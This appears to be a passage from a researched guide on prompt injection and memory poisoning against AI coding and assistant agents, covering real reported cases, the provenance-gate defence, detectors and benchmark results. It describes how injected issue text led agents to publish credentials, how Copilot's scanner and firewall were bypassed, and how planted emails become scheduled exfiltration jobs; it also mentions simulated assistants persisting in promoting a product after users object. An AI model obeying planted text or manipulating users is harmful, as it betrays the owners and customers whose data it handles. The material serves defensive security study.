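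The commenter can't see the secrets, but the run has the access that the repository's maintainers gave it. If the agent reads the comment and can run commands, instructions in the comment may lead it to look up the secrets and publish them. GitHub withholds secrets by default when a pull request comes from a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository, but ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) warns that some repositories use a different trigger that makes the secrets available.

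Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a workflow in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, that inserted the title and text of each new issue into the agent's prompt. The developers had prevented the text from running directly as a command, but the model could still read it and follow instructions in it. The workflow had access to keys for Gemini and Google Cloud and to a GitHub token that could be used to change code. In a private copy of the repository with test credentials, a malicious issue made the agent write the Gemini key and the GitHub token into the issue itself. In the real repository, anyone could have read them there. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

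Daelman's employer, the security company Aikido, found similar workflows at at least five Fortune 500 companies but has not named them. CyberScoop reports that Daelman thinks the problem extends well beyond Gemini CLI. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are safer by default because only people who can change the repository's code can start them. One setting removes that limit in either product, but Codex has a separate protection that the maintainers would also have to weaken.

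*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a way around the limit in Claude Code that worked even when nobody had changed the setting. Anthropic's software accepted any GitHub App, a type of automated account. Anyone can create an app and use it to open an issue in a public repository, even if nobody has installed it there. Anthropic had apparently assumed that a repository's administrators would have installed the app. The software also checked that the sender was human in one of its two modes, but not in the mode that runs a saved prompt.

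RyotaK's attack therefore combined unauthorised invocation with prompt injection. The app started the agent, and the issue contained text that resembled an error message. Claude Code treated the text as a sign that it had failed to read the issue, and ran the commands in the text to recover. This exposed credentials that an attacker could exchange for a token with permission to change the code. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the repository for the GitHub version of Claude Code, so an attacker could have added malicious code there and spread it to every project that used that version. Anthropic fixed the sender check on 16 January 2026, four days after RyotaK's report.

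RyotaK also found that anyone could start Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues. That was deliberate, since strangers often report bugs, but many projects copied the example and inherited its risks. An attacker could make the agent reveal a token in the run's public summary, then use that token to edit other people's issues, including a trusted user's issue before Claude Code read it. Anthropic now turns off the public summary by default, and Claude Code ignores issues and comments edited after the run was triggered.

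That second protection needs an accurate record of when the trigger occurred. In August 2026, CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* described how a collaborator who could comment and manage labels, but not start the agent, could shift the cutoff. After a maintainer started a run, the collaborator would cause another event of the same kind. Claude Code used the time of the later event, so it accepted text written after the maintainer had authorised the run. CodeAnt AI points out that the system correctly stopped the collaborator from starting a run, but still let them change what an authorised run would read. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5. It was less exposed than the flaws RyotaK found, because a stranger would first have needed a role in the project.

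A maintainer may also start the run without seeing the instruction. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes an attack by the researcher Aonan Guan that worked on agents from three companies. In the version for GitHub's Copilot agent, Guan put the instruction in an HTML comment, which GitHub leaves out when it displays an issue. A maintainer would see only a harmless request and assign the issue to Copilot. Claude Code's GitHub software removes such comments before the model reads them, but that would not have stopped a visible instruction.

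GitHub had given Copilot three further protections, and ThreatCluster's copy of Guan's report explains how each failed:

- Copilot hid secrets from the commands it ran, but those commands could still inspect other programs on the same computer that held them.
- A scanner looked for GitHub tokens in the agent's work before publication, but it did not recognise them after a simple change of encoding.
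- A firewall limited which sites the agent could contact, but it had to allow GitHub, where the agent published the stolen data in a pull request.

GitHub called the exposed secrets a known limitation of its design and said it was looking for ways to restrict them. In the same research, Guan attacked Claude Code Security Review, a separate Anthropic tool that checks pull requests. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity at 9.4 and blocked the command Guan used, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objected that another command could get the same information, and recommended allowing each agent only the tools it needs. That is sound advice, because a tool that reviews strangers' pull requests has to read text they wrote.

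The attacks on Slack AI, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot were demonstrations. There is stronger evidence of actual harm from attacks on coding agents, because criminals used a similar weakness against Cline in February 2026. RyotaK, who reported about 50 ways to get around Claude Code's controls on running commands, advises against letting people without write access start it, even in a workflow with few permissions.

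### When a colleague asks for what only the owner may see

Suppose the owner of the contact-form company connects an agent to their own files and adds it to a channel shared with the support staff. A colleague asks what salary the company is offering a new manager. The agent finds the answer in a file that the owner is allowed to open but the colleague isn't, and it replies with the figure.

The colleague asked openly, under their own name, and had permission to question the agent, so nobody planted an instruction. They may not have known that the salary was confidential. The agent wrongly used the owner's access to answer someone else's question. This is an access-control failure, and a model that ignored every injected instruction would still make the same mistake. In the attack on Slack AI, by contrast, such a model would have ignored the attacker's message and simply given the victim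 their key.

Correct permissions would not have prevented EchoLeak either. Copilot could read only what the employee could read, and the question came from the employee. A company has to deal with both problems, and success with one is little evidence of success with the other.

The company could make the agent look up files with the permissions of whoever is asking. The agent could then look up the salary for the owner, but posting the figure in a shared channel would reveal it to everyone there. The software could answer in the channel using only files that every member may open, or send the owner's answer privately. It should also keep the owner's private conversations out of the channel's context window. Otherwise the agent could repeat a figure from one of them without opening the file, and no check on the file would apply.

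It would be easier to tell the agent in its standing prompt not to share confidential information. But the model would then have to judge what is confidential and who may know it, and a colleague could claim that the owner had already agreed. The software could check such a claim by messaging the owner privately. That would work for occasional requests, but owners who received many might as well answer the questions themselves.

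## Planted instructions that take effect later

An agent that keeps notes can act on a stranger's text weeks after reading it. By then the attacker may no longer be active, and the text may affect what the agent does through a different channel from the one it arrived by. Someone investigating the harmful run will find an ordinary request from the owner and a note in the agent's memory.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, call this a sleeper channel. In their fictional example, a member of a Telegram group asks Alice's agent to install a skill (a saved, reusable procedure) that collects the morning news. The skill works, but three weeks later, when Alice asks for a tax summary by email, the agent also forwards her last fifty messages to an address she has never seen.

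An agent can save text to its memory without anyone asking it to. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files, with a daily log for running notes and a separate file for lasting facts and preferences. When a conversation is about to exceed the context window, OpenClaw silently prompts the agent to write down what is worth keeping, then compresses the rest. The contents of an email the agent read that morning can end up in the notes, in the agent's own words.

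*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes memory poisoning as tampering with a store that keeps no record of where its contents came from, and argues that decades-old operating-system defences apply. The paper is right that this record is missing, but recording which program wrote a file, as an operating system does, is not enough for an agent that writes its own notes, often from several people's text at once.

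### Where the text waits and what sets it off

Maloyan and Namiot classify these attacks along two axes. One is where the planted text is when it takes effect:

| Where the text waits | How it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Context window | The agent reads it again in the same session |
| Long-term memory | The agent retrieves it in a later session |
| Skill | The agent runs the saved procedure |
| File | Another program reads the file |
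| Scheduled job | A timer runs the job without the agent |

The other axis is how far the effect is from the point of entry. The text may take effect in the same session, in a later session on the same channel, or through a different channel. It may also reach someone else, such as one of the owner's contacts, or run in a different program.

Of the 25 combinations, five are impossible, and earlier research had covered two: ordinary prompt injection within a session, and memory poisoning within one channel. Maloyan and Namiot illustrate four more and leave the other 14 aside. In one of the four, the owner asks the agent to follow an online guide to setting up a command line, and the agent copies a malicious line into the startup file. The owner's terminal runs that line the next time it opens, when restricting the agent's tools would be too late.

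### From an email to a scheduled job

Their main scenario follows OpenClaw's code as it stood on 27 April 2026:

1. An attacker emails a helpful-sounding tip about a daily "health check", with a webhook address in the text.
2. The agent summarises the email in a memory note, which includes the address.
3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the daily health check from that email.
4. The agent retrieves the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address.
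5. The scheduler runs the job every day, with nothing further from the attacker.

OpenClaw lets only the owner use its scheduling tool. That check comes at the fourth step, and the job passes because the owner did ask for it. An approval request at the same step would probably not help either, because the owner would see the agent calling the scheduling tool, as expected, with no sign that a stranger had supplied the address. OpenClaw requires approval for some shell commands, but that control does not cover the scheduler, and it applies to the command regardless of where its contents came from.

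The case is difficult because the agent arguably did what it was told. The owner asked for the health check in the email, and an honest monitoring service would also supply an address for the results. Nothing in the wording marks the address as malicious, so the most useful fact is who supplied it, and the agent's memory no longer contains that fact by the time the owner needs it.

The attack also works only if the owner has switched on scheduling and outbound network access, which Maloyan and Namiot do not include in their baseline configuration.

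### The provenance gate

Their proposed defence keeps that fact. When text arrives, the software around the model labels it with its channel, its sender and the sender's device. The owner decides which senders and devices to trust. Whenever the agent makes something new, such as a note or a tool call, the new item inherits the sources of everything that went into it:

S(new item) = S(input 1) ∪ S(input 2) ∪ … ∪ S(input n)

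Here S(x) is the set of sources behind x, and ∪ combines sets. Every source stays in the set, however often the model summarises or rewords the text. Before an action with lasting or outside effects, a gate checks whether all of the action's sources belong to the trusted set, T. If any do not, the gate blocks the action unless the owner has approved it.

Leaving out the standing prompt and other text from the owner, the scenario works out like this:

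- S(email) = {attacker}
- S(note) = S(email) = {attacker}
- S(request) = {owner}
- S(scheduled job) = S(request) ∪ S(note) = {owner, attacker}

The attacker is not in T, so the gate stops the job at the fourth step. OpenClaw's existing check covered only the request, which came from the owner.

A simpler design would show the labels to the model and ask it to be careful. OpenClaw already does something similar by putting markers and a security warning around outside text. Maloyan and Namiot gave a model that warning, the memory note and the owner's request, and the model scheduled a job that reported to the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials. In a two-stage version, it did so in 7 of 10. The samples are small and they do not name the model, but the results show that the warning is unreliable in this scenario.

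Each approval under the gate applies to one exact action. The software computes a SHA-256 hash of the action's type, arguments and target, the owner's device, and the list of items that contributed to the action. The owner approves that hash on a separate device, over a connection the model cannot write to. The approval expires and includes a single-use random number. If the agent changed one letter of the address, the hash would no longer match. A second attempt to create the same job would fail because the first had used up the number. An approval sent in the conversation, as in BodySnatcher, would not count.

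The owner still has to spot the problem, and has a reasonable chance of doing so if the screen shows the address and the name of the stranger who sent it. Maloyan and Namiot suggest displaying the full action but acknowledge that people may misread a long description.

### What the proof assumes

Maloyan and Namiot prove a soundness theorem: every action the gate allows either has only trusted sources or has a fresh approval, from someone the owner trusts, for exactly that action. The proof rests on seven assumptions:

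1. Every time the agent reads or writes a tracked item, it passes through one of ten checkpoints.
2. Source labels come from the authenticated channel, and the model cannot change them.
3. The software can list everything that contributed to an action, and it blocks the action if it can't.
4. Approvals arrive only through a hardware-protected channel that the model cannot write to.
5. Each approval has a signature that nobody can forge, and the software verifies it independently.
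6. Each approval's random number is unique, and the record of used numbers survives restarts and simultaneous requests.
7. Nobody can find two actions with the same hash, and the software always encodes the same action in the same way.

The theorem follows fairly directly from these assumptions, but a working agent may struggle to satisfy them, as OpenClaw's past flaws suggest. Because OpenClaw trusted changeable display names, it would have labelled a message with the wrong source. It also lost its record of Nextcloud Talk requests on restart, and losing a record of approvals in the same way would break the sixth assumption. The first assumption is probably the hardest to meet, because a skill that reaches the operating system directly could avoid every checkpoint. Maloyan and Namiot therefore require a sandbox around the whole system.

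Even if all seven hold, the gate would treat a customer's email as the support manager's own text once she had forwarded it.

So far, the gate is mainly a design. Maloyan and Namiot have written its decision code and connected five of the ten checkpoints along the scheduling route, with stand-ins for some of OpenClaw's functions. In one of their 42 tests, the gate blocks the scripted attack, and in another it allows a harmless job that came only from the owner. Thirteen of the tests only confirm that the cited OpenClaw code is where the paper says it is. They have not tried the gate in a deployed agent or against an attacker who adapts to it. They preregistered a larger study, with at least 200 runs per condition and 50 harmless turns between the planted text and its effect, but do not appear to have published results yet.

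### How often poisoned memories take effect

Other researchers have measured the earlier part of the chain, in which outside text enters memory and affects a later session. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save false memories about their users. Warnings added to the prompt helped some models more than others and did not consistently protect against adaptive attacks.

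In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and a similar agent, Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. On OpenClaw, 34% of attempts put the attacker's instruction into memory, and 17% of those stored instructions influenced a later session. The figures for Hermes were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

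Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely each agent uses its memory. Hermes saves more and loads its saved memory into every new session, whereas they describe OpenClaw as retrieving memories only when the agent searches for them. But *Agents of Chaos* describes OpenClaw as automatically loading its file of lasting facts into private sessions, so the need to search may explain less of the difference than they suggest. Dash and colleagues also simplified delivery in their tests. For email, Slack and web pages, they gave the agent the planted text without making it fetch the text, and they labelled it as untrusted data, though a real agent might see no such label.

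They also tried four existing prompt injection detectors. The best caught 68% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless text, but it caught only 43% of the attacks that contained no explicit instruction. For example, a document might state that staff normally re-enter their password at a certain web address. The agent saves this as a fact about the company, and a detector that looks for instructions misses it.

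Results also depend on the memory software. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five open-source memory systems using GPT-5.6-Luna. They added planted text to one tool result in the first session, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new session. The table shows the share of these series in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once after the first session. The second column shows results for planted text that another model had refined by trial and error for each memory system.

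| Memory system | Plain text | Refined text | With about 50 earlier conversations in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |

The last column comes from longer series with more varied tasks, so the fuller memory is not the only reason its figures are lower. Even so, Yang and colleagues found that the planted text had to compete with more memories for retrieval, so people who have used an agent for months may face less risk. The risk is also lower when counted by individual task. With a full memory, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at most 5% of later tasks.

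Stored text did not always have an effect. Graphiti kept some version of the text in 98% of the plain-text series but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks, because its search returns short facts about how things are related and often leaves out the original wording.

In all five systems, the planted text also spread to new memories. An agent that acts on a poisoned note may record what it did, and the new record repeats the instruction. An owner who deletes the original note may therefore leave copies behind. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording which memories and actions depend on which sources, so that an owner can trace and remove everything that came from a bad email.

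### Agents that read without being asked

OpenClaw also has a "heartbeat", which wakes the agent at intervals to check mail, messages and news feeds. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these checks run by default in the same session as the owner's conversation. If the agent decides that nothing needs attention, what it read stays in the context window but the owner sees nothing, whereas in the email scenario the owner at least remembers the email.

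Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted false posts there. Some recommended a version of a program with a known security hole. Others praised a risky financial product or cited papers that don't exist. None of the posts gave the agents an order, so this was misinformation and not prompt injection. The agents were convinced more by comments that all agreed with a post than by a moderator's name on it. This is worrying because an attacker can easily create extra accounts to post such comments.

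After the agent had read a post, the researchers posed as the owner and asked it to save its notes, then gave it a related task in a new session. The agent saved the false claim in 27% of runs when casually asked to jot down anything interesting, and in 91% when explicitly asked to review the whole session. After the explicit request, the claim misled the agent in the new session in 76% of runs, or 42% if the agent could search the web. When nobody asked the agent to save anything, the claim never reached long-term memory, but OpenClaw can also save notes by itself before it compresses a long conversation.

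As in the email scenario, the owner gives a sensible order without knowing what it covers. Someone who asks an agent to save what it learned today is probably thinking of their own conversation with it, not a post it read while they were away.

The experiments used the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw and Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. In February, a contributor proposed removing uneventful heartbeats from the session's record. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the underlying problem, because background reading still happens in the owner's session. Reading in a separate session would keep most of that material out of the owner's session, although the agent would still have to pass on anything it thought the owner should know.

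Attackers can also exploit agents that make suggestions without being asked. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the assistant could keep promoting a seller's product after the user objected, either by adjusting its argument or by offering help that made the product easier to adopt. The seller had written its text before the conversation began and took no further part.

### When nearly everything has an untrusted source

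The main objection to the provenance gate is that labels accumulate. Maloyan and Namiot count everything that has appeared in the context window since the session began as a possible influence on each action. This caution is reasonable because nobody can tell which words influenced the model. But after one email from a stranger, every later message or file change in that session needs approval, and any note the agent writes carries the stranger's label into future sessions. Because the approved hash covers the list of contributing items, if a new email arrived before the agent retried an approved action, the owner would have to approve the action again.

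At the contact-form company, every run starts with a stranger's text. The gate would require approval for each summary the agent posts to the staff chat, so a hundred submissions would mean a hundred requests. People who receive that many will soon approve them without looking, and they would approve an attacker's request along with the rest. Maloyan and Namiot plan to measure how much the gate hinders 50 harmless tasks, but they don't yet have figures to answer this objection.

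Dropping labels to reduce the number of approvals is risky. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory that gives less weight to less trusted sources. The attack succeeded every time when the attacker's claim arrived through a tool the agent trusted and inherited that tool's trust level, but never when the claim kept the label of its original source. The defence also made the agent reject a true correction from a low-trust source, so it gave a wrong answer where an agent without the defence was right.

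Some designs try to ask the owner less often by judging each part of an action separately. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) requires more trustworthy support for riskier actions and checks the support for each of an action's arguments. A memory the owner has confirmed therefore cannot justify using an unrelated address that came from a stranger. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) let the software repair an action instead of asking about it. If a stranger's note supplies the recipient of a payment but a trusted bill names the right one, the software substitutes the name from the bill. In six banking tests with an agent deliberately made vulnerable, the attack succeeded every time without this defence and never with it, but the attacks were not adapted to the defence.

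MemLineage also estimates how strongly each source influenced a new memory, and ignores weak influences. This keeps labels from spreading everywhere, but an attacker can exploit it. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewriting, so the fifth link has a strength of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the software would ignore that link and, by default, treat the fifth version as trusted. A lower threshold would catch it but bring back many of the unnecessary warnings. Checking arguments can also miss an attack, because it shows where a value came from but not why the agent acted. A stranger's note could lead the agent to cancel a real order whose number came from the company's records.

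The objection is strongest against requiring the owner's approval for every message an agent sends, and much weaker against requiring it for actions whose effects outlast the run. Most owners rarely create a scheduled job, install a skill or change a startup file, so they would have time to read each request properly. In the email scenario, the owner would answer one extra question, just before a daily job using the stranger's address is created.

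## How often models obey planted instructions

Language models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of its attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and in 0.56% against Claude Opus 5, which came out about two months later, in July 2026. But the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, and it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios even against Opus 5. Relying on the model alone is therefore risky, because a stranger can also submit a public form many times.

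### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers train models to give instructions different weight depending on their source. The developer's and owner's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from a tool or a web page has no authority of its own. A training example might pair a request to summarise an email with an email containing an instruction to send the whole inbox. The model earns a reward for writing the summary, but not if it sends the inbox. Other examples need to contain harmless instructions, or the model may learn to refuse whenever a document contains an instruction.

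This makes the model tend to follow the ranking, but software does not enforce it. Liang, Hu and colleagues point out in *SIEVE* that such training makes a model more resistant but does not check whether a particular action has an approved source. The ranking also depends on the software labelling the text correctly. When Copilot Studio puts the maker's instruction and a stranger's words into one message, the model cannot reliably rank them separately.

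Training a model on more examples of attacks does not always make it better at resisting new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B. They retrained one copy of the model on the 7,132 successful attacks found by one tool, and another copy on the 4,282 found by the other. They then tried three new attacks on each copy. The most successful attack on the first copy hijacked 19 of 40 tasks, and the most successful attack on the second hijacked 11.

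Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose ones on which simple attacks already worked. Still, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the attacking tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the model saw thousands of examples but few kinds of attack. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it.

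That check is meant to keep the agent working, because standard training can teach it to stop whenever something looks suspicious. Stopping may be acceptable when a run handles one form submission, but if a nightly run handles every submission, one malicious submission could stop the agent from answering anyone.

### Classifiers that screen the input

An input classifier is a separate model that reads outside text before the agent acts on it and estimates how likely the text is to contain an injected instruction. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software can remove the text, stop the run or ask a person to review it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate messages. The guardrail that failed in PromptArmor's test of Agent Builder was an input classifier.

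Genuine messages usually far outnumber attacks, so even a small rate of false alarms matters. Suppose the contact-form company received 10,000 genuine messages and ten attacks in a month, and its detector matched the best one that Dash and colleagues tried, which caught 68% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. The detector would flag about 100 genuine messages and seven attacks, and three attacks would reach the agent. About 14 of every 15 warnings would be false, so staff might soon stop reading them carefully.

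The company must also decide what to do with a flagged message. PromptGuard, a detection tool in the PIPETTE experiments, discards the whole email or document, including anything the agent needed from it. Against one type of attack on Qwen3-4B, it blocked slightly more attempts than PIPETTE did, but the agent completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time, according to Help Net Security. For a contact form, passing flagged messages to staff would be better than deleting them, since some will come from customers.

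Anthropic screens the text going into the model and, in some products, the actions it tries to take. Its "probes" check the results of tool calls for text that looks like an injected instruction. An optional setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call. This second check helps because a request that looks ordinary can still lead to an odd action, such as emailing a customer list to a new address.

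### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers need to know whether a defence stops attacks and also whether the agent can still do its job. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures both, using 97 everyday tasks in simulated services. A calendar task of this kind might run as follows:

1. The simulated user asks who else is coming to a networking event.
2. The test places an instruction in the event's description, telling the agent to email an outside address.
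3. The agent looks up the event, reads the description and carries on until it gives a final answer.
4. A program checks whether the answer names the right people and whether the agent sent the attacker's email.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Task completion is the share of runs in which it did what the user wanted, and researchers usually measure it both with and without attacks. The two results can occur in any combination. An agent might give the user the correct names from a calendar and also send the email the attacker asked for. An agent that refuses to open the calendar would avoid the attack but fail the user's task.

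For this reason, a single combined score can mislead. Liang and colleagues multiply the share of attacks that fail by the share of tasks completed without an attack. On AgentDojo, 0.34% of attacks succeeded against their defence and the agent completed 87.63% of tasks, for a score of about 0.873. An agent that obeyed 10% of attacks and completed 97% of tasks would get the same score, but it would be much riskier to connect to a customer database.

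The measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes some older models, judged its attacked runs in two ways. A language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of them as compromised, while a set of fixed checks counted 15.4%.

A more serious limitation is that AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed and public. According to Liang and colleagues, the attacks differ mainly in how they present the instruction, for example as a system message or an important notice. A developer can train a model until these attacks nearly always fail and still not know how it would respond to a new one. Anthropic reports that Claude models score close to the maximum on most public tests of this kind.

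In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could defeat defences whose reported attack success rates were near zero. The PIPETTE experiments a year later had similar results. Standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks that the researchers had picked as weak spots. Those tasks were harder to defend than the full set, so persistence alone does not explain the higher rate.

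### Results from 2026

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, is unusually detailed about prompt injection. The results below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it answers.

| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | An automated tool that had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models | 200 | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | Probes: 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
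| Operating a computer through its screen | An automated tool that had practised on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios | Probes: 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | Professional testers' attacks | 10 | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios | Auto mode: 0%; 0 of 129 |

Each row has its own attacker, scenarios and number of attempts, so the table does not show that browsing is riskier than coding. Models can be compared within one test, but their order changes from test to test. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 was slightly more resistant than Opus 5 in the coding test, with an attack success rate of 0.45%. In the browsing test, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, far more often than those on Opus 5. An owner therefore can't assume that a model with a good coding result will be as resistant to instructions planted in form submissions, which none of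 these three tests covers.

With probes on, the attacker succeeded in 11 coding scenarios against Mythos 5, up from eight without them, even though its share of successful attempts fell slightly. The probes are unlikely to have helped the attacker, since small differences like these may be due to chance.

Much of the independent evidence comes from one company, Gray Swan, which tests AI models for security weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are now old models.

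The contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. A real outsider would have to find that out or guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that must work in a single turn.

In one respect, though, the contest may understate the danger to an unattended agent. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer. When a form starts an agent, there may be no user to read that answer. The more resistant models carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases, but many of those attacks did not count because the final answer revealed them.

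Gray Swan later turned attacks from a new round of the contest into a benchmark, which Anthropic used to test Opus 5. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Without added safeguards, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance with 15. Anthropic reports a 20.0% chance within 15 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards switched on.

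In late 2026, Gray Swan also began publishing results for many companies' models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, did worst, at 94.3%. The choice of model matters a great deal, especially for a company that hosts its own model without a supplier adding safeguards.

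Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also supplied the automated attacker for two of Anthropic's tests, so the tracker and the system card are less independent than they may appear. Other developers have published less. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of work, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 covered only connections to other services and used known attacks. Google had published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.

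### One attempt and many

The success rate of a single attempt understates the risk to an open trigger channel, because someone who can submit a form once can usually submit it a hundred times with little effort. A person who received the same strange request for the twentieth time would probably notice, but if an agent keeps no memory between runs, nothing in its context window reveals the earlier failures.

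If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 100, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be very inaccurate. In an earlier Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

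The main reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one company in a hundred has an agent that always obeys a certain text, and the other 99 have agents that never do. The average success rate is 1%, but sending the text to every company a hundred times would still succeed at only one of them. The results for Opus 5 show a similar pattern. In the screen-operating test, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios, but all the successes came in one.

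This clustering protects most companies, but it does not reduce the expected number of successes. If an attacker sends one message to each of 10,000 companies and the average success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of successes is 20, whether or not the attempts are independent. An attacker who does not care which company's data they get can move on to the next form.

In Gray Swan's contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants did not run out of attacks that worked. Successful attacks were also often reusable. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. The 44 attacks in their sample that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One template, with very small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

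An attacker can therefore practise on their own copy of a product and send the target only the text that worked. That first real attempt could have a much higher chance of success than the published average, though the chance would drop if the target's standing prompt or tools differed from the copy's.

Detection can change the result considerably. Suppose the company notices each failed attempt with probability d and then blocks the attacker for good. With unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding, P, is the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of failing unnoticed and being able to try again:

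P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

Solving for P gives:

P = p / (p + d(1 − p))

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), an attacker who keeps trying unnoticed will eventually succeed. If the company notices one failure in ten, the attacker's chance falls to about 9%. If it notices half of them, the chance is about 2%. Even a detector that misses many attempts can therefore help, provided that someone acts on its warnings. But blocking someone permanently from a public form is hard, because they can return with a new email address and network connection.

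A rate limit reduces the number of attempts, n, or makes the attacker wait. At Claude Code's limit of 30 starts an hour, a hundred attempts would take a little over three hours, which would do little to deter an attacker. A limit of five submissions a day from one sender would spread them over 20 days and give staff more time to notice. Neither limit affects attempts that the attacker makes on their own copy of the system.

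The attacker has less control with passive delivery. A planted calendar event has another chance to work each time the user asks about that day, so the number of attempts depends on the user's habits. Sending 50 invitations would allow more attempts, but the victim would probably notice them.

### Whether 99% is good enough

Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the 1% of attacks that still work and use them. Developers would not accept a fix for SQL injection that let through 1% of malicious queries. A test score also covers only the attacks that the testers tried, and attackers can try others.

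The developers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Anthropic's browser extension 1% of the time, and describes this as a meaningful risk. The developers argue that several imperfect layers of defence make attacks harder and less reliable. Anthropic adds that real attackers do not know how the target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

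Layers of defence can help a great deal if they fail in different cases. If a model obeys 1% of attacks and a second check misses 10% of those, only 0.1% get through. Anthropic says its probes and its action classifier fail independently because the probes examine incoming text and the classifier examines outgoing actions. That difference alone doesn't guarantee independence, because text that resembles ordinary business and asks for an ordinary-looking action could get past both. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 with thinking, the probes cut successful attempts by about 70% in the coding test but by only 28% in the screen-operating test.

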